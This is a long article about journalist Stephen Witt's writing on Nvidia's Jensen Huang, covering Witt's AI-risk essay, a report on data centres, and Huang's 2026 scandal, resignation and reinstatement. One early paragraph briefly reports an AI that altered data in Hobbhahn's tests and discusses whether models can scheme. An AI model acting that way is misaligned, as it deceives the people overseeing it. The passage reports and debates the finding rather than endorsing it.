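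Witt's final claim is that AI "definitely could" wipe out humanity if it had a pathogen laboratory, the wrong safety guidelines and "enough intelligence". This is nearly true by definition, since enough intelligence means enough to do it. People disagree about how likely those conditions are. But a risk doesn't have to be certain to deserve attention, and Witt's evidence is a good reason to reject Huang's view that the question isn't serious.

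Witt includes some of the sceptics in his essay. LeCun sees AI as an amplifier of human intelligence. Tang, whose job is to get round AI safeguards, worries that AI is "sometimes too dumb to understand what it's doing". He isn't worried about runaway superintelligence. The disagreement among Witt's own experts makes the comparison with 1939 doubtful, because physicists then agreed within months that fission could make a bomb.

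The computer scientist Cal Newport raises a more basic objection in *When it Comes to AI*, though he was answering another commentator, not Witt. A language model doesn't change after training. The same fixed network produces every word, and Newport argues that such a network can't want, plot or plan. If he's right, it makes no sense to fear that a chatbot secretly wishes to survive. But the AI in Hobbhahn's tests altered the data, whether or not it wanted anything, and a fixed network can still carry out a long plan if it keeps rereading its own output and acting on it.

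### Inside the data centers

In late October 2025, The New Yorker published Witt's report on the data centers where companies train and run AI. It also ran in the print issue dated November 3. The largest data centers can use as much electricity as Philadelphia, a city of about 1.6 million people. NextDraft's *Center Stage* quotes a passage about one where a guard with a bulletproof vest and a Taser took Witt's phone, and Witt picked up earplugs before he went in. Another was a huge, nearly empty site behind a fence and several vehicle checkpoints. A row of numbered white sheds in one corner, each several football fields long, reminded Witt of the livestock barns at the Minnesota State Fair. The blogger Reece (2025) thought the article contained little new information but conveyed the scale well, and enjoyed an anecdote about a farmer who uses Claude.

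Witt explained on EconTalk why AI data centers have to be so large. The transformer turned AI into a heavy industry, in which warehouses full of chips run day and night to extract intelligence from data, like an oil refinery. More computing power makes AI smarter, and smarter AI has more uses, so companies want still more computing power.

The New Yorker's editors asked how long this could last. One threat is that AI could need fewer chips as it becomes more efficient. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model it had trained cheaply on older Nvidia chips, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day. The shares recovered within weeks, and Huang said investors had misunderstood. Witt's reasoning implies that Huang was right, because people would find more uses for cheaper AI and Nvidia would sell more chips.

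The other threat is timing. Witt told Lichtenberg in December that companies might spend heavily on data centers and chips and not earn the money back soon enough, so that "everything crashes for a little while". He thought this might already be happening. But he expected the technology to survive a crash, and predicted that within ten years people would use AI as often as they use the internet or electricity. Huang also likes to compare AI to electricity, and the two men hardly differ on how important AI is.

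## Witt's reassessment of Huang and current work in 2026

For most of 2026, Witt still described Huang much as he had in the biography, as a frightening boss he nonetheless liked. He publicly changed his mind in November, when Huang lost his job for 11 days over a scandal.

### Before the scandal

In late April Witt gave an interview for CBS Sunday Morning that never aired. After the scandal broke, the interviewer published an excerpt in *Jensen Huang is a Family Man* (Pogue, 2026) and said part of the fun was seeing what had and hadn't aged well.

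Pogue suggested that Huang was one of the last good guys among tech billionaires, and Witt agreed. He said that other chief executives were having midlife crises, but Huang had already had his and "come out the other side". He said Huang "really is a family man", citing the fact that both of his children worked at Nvidia and contrasting him with Elon Musk. He also said that "there's no attempt to hide the real Jensen from the media", which he called his favourite thing about Huang.

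Witt was open about Huang's temper. He described Huang making people stand up in front of 20 or 30 colleagues and shouting at them for an hour, with insults that hurt because they were fairly accurate. Employees put up with it partly because Nvidia had made them rich. Witt had read that half of them were worth more than $25 million. He also saw a "cult-leader aspect" to Huang, though Huang's prophecies, unlike a cult leader's, came true.

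By then Huang had become close to President Trump, and the two had appeared in public together seven times in a year. Witt thought Trump listened to Huang more than to anyone else in Silicon Valley. Huang had used that influence to get a ban on sales to China lifted, against the wishes of the national security establishment.

Witt returned to the subject on September 23 in an NPR interview with Juana Summers. *Understanding Jensen Huang's AI optimism and how it influences President Trump* (Donevan, Ermyas and Summers, 2026) introduced Huang as "a relentless AI optimist with the president's ear".

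Huang explained his optimism the same day on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast. According to 董's Chinese summary, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he said AI was software with a goal but no will of its own, and that engineers could make it safe by isolating it in closed test environments. He said a company that thought it had lost control of its AI should not release anything until it regained control. He also said Nvidia put 80 percent of its research effort into checking its designs, while AI companies put about 80 percent into making their systems more capable, and he wanted them to reverse the ratio.

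This was a much better answer than the one about the microwave oven in 2023, and fuller than any Huang had given Witt before. But it assumes that the isolation works and that competing companies will choose to hold back, both of which Witt had doubted in his essay on AI risk.

### Resignation and return

On October 29 The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, a former director of Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore. Hoo (2026) writes in *Jensen Huang biographer Stephen Witt on Nvidia founder’s ‘cult of personality’* that Alice Huang is accused of smuggling Nvidia chips worth a reported $7.5 billion to China. US intelligence agencies also reportedly suspect her of spying for China. The accusations remain unproven.

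Huang resigned on November 12, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. On November 23 Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. Harvey Jones remained chairman.

The board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour and that, after hearing from senior US officials, it was confident his return posed no risk to national security. It said the reports concerned a foreign intelligence effort that had targeted Huang. A committee of independent directors is still investigating. The board also set up a committee to oversee export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

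Huang's return surprised people because the board had not intended to bring him back, Holt (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately*. Berman (2026) reported in *The Indispensable Man* that Trump had urged the directors to restore Huang and sent Vice President Vance to talk to them. Nvidia's shares jumped roughly 30 percent when the market opened, Combs (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*.

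### The essay of November 12

The New York Times published Witt's essay "I Wrote Jensen Huang's Biography. Here's What Led to His Downfall" on the day Huang resigned. Witt argued that Huang fell because years of being right had made him recklessly sure of himself, not because he had failed at technology or business.

When Witt met him in 2023, Huang seemed humble. He gave his employees the credit, was friendly to waiters, and once left a $1,000 tip after breakfast at Denny's, a cheap American diner chain. Witt gradually came to suspect that this was an act, "performed not for the observer but to flatter himself". He thought the real Huang was arrogant and could hardly bear disagreement. Contradicting him even on something trivial "was like lighting a fuse", and the resulting tirade could last an hour or more.

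The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang downfall* (2026) summarises the rest of the argument. Nvidia's employees flattered Huang to his face and complained in whispers after he left, and their silence allowed him to behave like a tyrant. Huang won Trump's trust through flattery, then lobbied for looser controls on chip sales to China, which set him against officials who wanted a tough line on China, such as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Witt concluded that the downfall was ultimately political. He also thought nobody could replace Huang at Nvidia, and compared the company to the Chicago Bulls without Michael Jordan.

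Witt was less sure what to make of Huang's talk about his family. In passages quoted by the Korean reporter 김 (2026) in *젠슨 황, 늘 아내·자녀 얘기 해…위선적이고 오만*, Witt wrote that the affection had seemed real, that it was harder to tell whether this was an act, and that Huang had probably been deceiving himself considerably.

The essay doesn't quite connect its two explanations, overconfidence and politics. Overconfidence could explain why Huang took such risks, but not who told the newspapers or why they did so in October. The blogger Casemore (2026), in *What to Make of Jensen Huang’s Downfall*, considered the possible sources, including officials, competitors, customers and Nvidia's own staff, and concluded that outsiders couldn't know. Witt may be right that Huang's enemies in Washington brought him down, but it is a guess.

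Witt spoke to NPR again on the day the essay came out. The Taiwanese reporter 曾 (2026) writes in *最有資格評論黃仁勳的人開口了！傳記作者揭他致命弱點* that Witt said Huang had never wanted to let go of the company and had not prepared a successor in 33 years. Witt couldn't say whether Huang had left by choice or under pressure from the board.

### "He certainly fooled me"

The next day Witt was in Singapore to give a keynote speech at the writers' festival. He had received hundreds of requests from journalists in two weeks and had hurriedly rewritten the speech. He told Hoo, "I did not think it would end like this," though he had spent years imagining possible endings to Huang's story, including an AI apocalypse and a collapse in Nvidia's market share.

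Witt told Hoo that Huang had built a "cult of personality", and used this to explain the silence he had met while working on the book, when he asked people around Huang about infidelity. He thought they were making so much money from Huang that they "had no incentive to tell the truth". In April, he had described Huang's following in similar terms to Pogue, to explain why Nvidia's engineers loved their boss.

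"He fooled everybody, he certainly fooled me," Witt said. This was perhaps a bigger admission than he intended, because he had asked the right question, failed to get an answer, and still told Pogue that Huang was a family man who hid nothing from the media.

Witt also described the problem of finding a successor to Huang, who had about 60 direct reports and no clear second-in-command. The choice of Kress surprised Witt because her background was in finance. He said she couldn't sketch the inside of a GPU and explain what the parts were for.

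### What Witt knew and what he inferred

Witt had good evidence for much of what he wrote about Huang's behavior. He tracked down the waitress to confirm the tip. He interviewed some 200 people for the book, many of whom had seen Huang's rages, and Huang had shouted at him too. He also asked Huang about succession, and nobody disputes that Nvidia had no successor ready.

Later reporting supports Witt's account of Huang's temper. On November 20, The New York Times published accounts from more than a dozen current and former employees, who described Huang insulting staff in front of their colleagues and insisting that it was good for them. *The dark side of Jensen Huang's genius* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that Huang's spokesman disputed the allegations. O'Malley presents the Times article as the cause of Huang's departure, but it came out eight days after he resigned.

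Other claims in the essay are less well sourced. For example, Witt wrote that a relationship between Huang and a senior Nvidia executive was an open secret in the company, and his source was one unnamed former employee.

Witt can only infer why Huang tipped the waitress $1,000. Huang left the money quietly, and Witt said Huang was showing off to himself. Witt could also have called it showing off if Huang had left the money in front of cameras. It's hard to think of a generous act that couldn't be explained this way, so the tip is weak evidence about whether Huang is a narcissist.

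In his most serious claim, about the chips, Witt told Hoo that Huang must have known Alice Huang was "running a smuggling operation". He argued that anyone who knew of China's ambition to lead the world in AI would have to be "wilfully stupid" to think that she had no connection with its government. At most this shows that Huang should have been suspicious, not that any smuggling took place or that he knew about it. Witt offered no document or witness. The claim also fits badly with Witt's view that Huang was irrationally confident and capable of deceiving himself about his family, since such a man could easily have overlooked a warning sign.

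### The reaction

On November 14 Musk wrote on X, "That writer is projecting his own mean spirit onto Jensen." Other social media users were angrier. They called Witt ungrateful and hypocritical for making money from Huang's life story and then attacking him when he was down, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *傳記作者爆料「黃仁勳私下如暴君」！社群反被灌爆*.

Musk was not neutral. His companies need Nvidia's chips, and Witt's biography describes him and Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, "begging" Huang for more of them. Shortly before Huang resigned, Musk had posted that he would be glad to work with him. Witt had joked to Hoo that if the two men worked together it would be "a titanic ego death match". Musk also did not address in his post whether Huang terrorised his staff. But he had a point about the tip, for which Witt chose the least generous explanation.

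Witt had already written about Huang's temper in the biography, so the charge that he turned on Huang only when it was safe is mostly wrong. The book shows Huang screaming at people, and its last interview ends with him screaming at Witt. In a 2025 interview with two Chinese reporters, which appears in *《英伟达之芯》作者解密“多面”黄仁勋* (程 and 罗, 2026), Witt said that Huang saw himself as one of the great men of history and had no patience with anyone in his way. Witt also owes Huang no gratitude, because a biographer's duty is to his readers, who would have had more reason to complain if he had kept quiet.

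Witt changed his judgment of Huang's underlying character. In *Jensen Huang, from hero to zero*, the former BBC journalist Cellan-Jones (2026) describes reading the biography in the summer. He noticed the tirades but thought that "deep down he appears to be a kind man", though he had lost his trust in Huang for another reason. In the November essay, Witt treats Huang's kindness as an act that hides his arrogance.

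Witt's essay is vague about when he changed his mind about Huang. He wrote that his suspicions grew "over time", which suggests he had them well before the scandal. If so, it's hard to see why he praised Huang's openness to Pogue in April. If they came only in November, he was reinterpreting old memories in light of the news and should have said so.

Huxiu's *《纽约时报》如何消费黄仁勋和他的皮衣？* (2026), a long article on a Chinese business site, criticizes The New York Times's coverage of Huang more broadly. It counts 36 pieces about him in four of the paper's news feeds between November 8 and 13, including two opinion columns within 24 hours, one mocking his leather jacket and the other by Witt. Huxiu sees a racial double standard because, it says, coverage of scandals involving white chief executives usually focuses on corporate governance. It also points to the paper's financial interests in AI and to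 Witt's earlier clash with Huang over the technology's risks.

Thirty-six pieces don't seem excessive when the head of the world's most valuable company is resigning amid allegations about a spy. Writers have dwelt at least as much on the cruelty of Steve Jobs and Musk. Huxiu is right that Witt had a stake in the argument about AI risk, and readers of the essay should know that. But he had never hidden the clash, which he included in his book.

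Witt doesn't seem to have answered Musk or the other critics in public. When Huang returned, 程 and 罗 described him as having gone silent.

### What Huang's return contradicted

In Singapore, Witt told Hoo that Nvidia would "have to go outside" for its next leader because Huang had tainted everyone close to him. He thought even Huang's most loyal lieutenants were unlikely to rally behind him. Yusof (2026) reports in *Who is Jensen Huang without Nvidia?* that Witt, in his keynote there, doubted Huang could, or would want to, be a chief executive again, and said "his motivation might be shot after this". Witt could imagine Huang having an identity crisis and devoting himself to philanthropy.

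Ten days later Huang had his old job back and said he couldn't wait to return to work. A video of his arrival at headquarters showed a jubilant crowd.

Witt's expectation of an outsider was plausible. Press reports said Nvidia had approached the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, though they also said employees were asking for Huang's return. Witt had acknowledged that Huang, as Nvidia's largest individual shareholder, might stay involved. He also warned that staff might leave for competitors such as AMD and Broadcom, but it's too early to tell whether they will.

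Still, he had most of the information he needed to predict the return. He knew that Nvidia had no second-in-command and that nobody there could imagine the company without Huang. He had told Pogue that Trump listened to Huang more than to any other executive in Silicon Valley. He seems to have let his disgust with Huang outweigh what he knew about Nvidia. Even his comparison with the Bulls suggested a return, since Jordan left the team in 1993, came back in 1995 and won three more championships.

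### Teaching and commentary

Witt went to Singapore partly to teach journalism at the Asia Creative Writing Programme. His other public work late in the year has mostly been commentary on Huang, alongside his magazine writing.

Witt spoke publicly again on December 2, little more than a week after the return, when he discussed Huang's appearance before the House of Representatives on the public radio programme Here & Now. Lawmakers had questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours about his personal relationships and the alleged smuggling, according to WBAA's *Jensen Huang's biographer weighs in on the Nvidia CEO's House testimony* (2026).

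Pogue writes that the scandal has made *The Thinking Machine* "a hot seller again". Witt doesn't appear to have announced an updated edition or another book, so new readers are getting the view of Huang he held before November.
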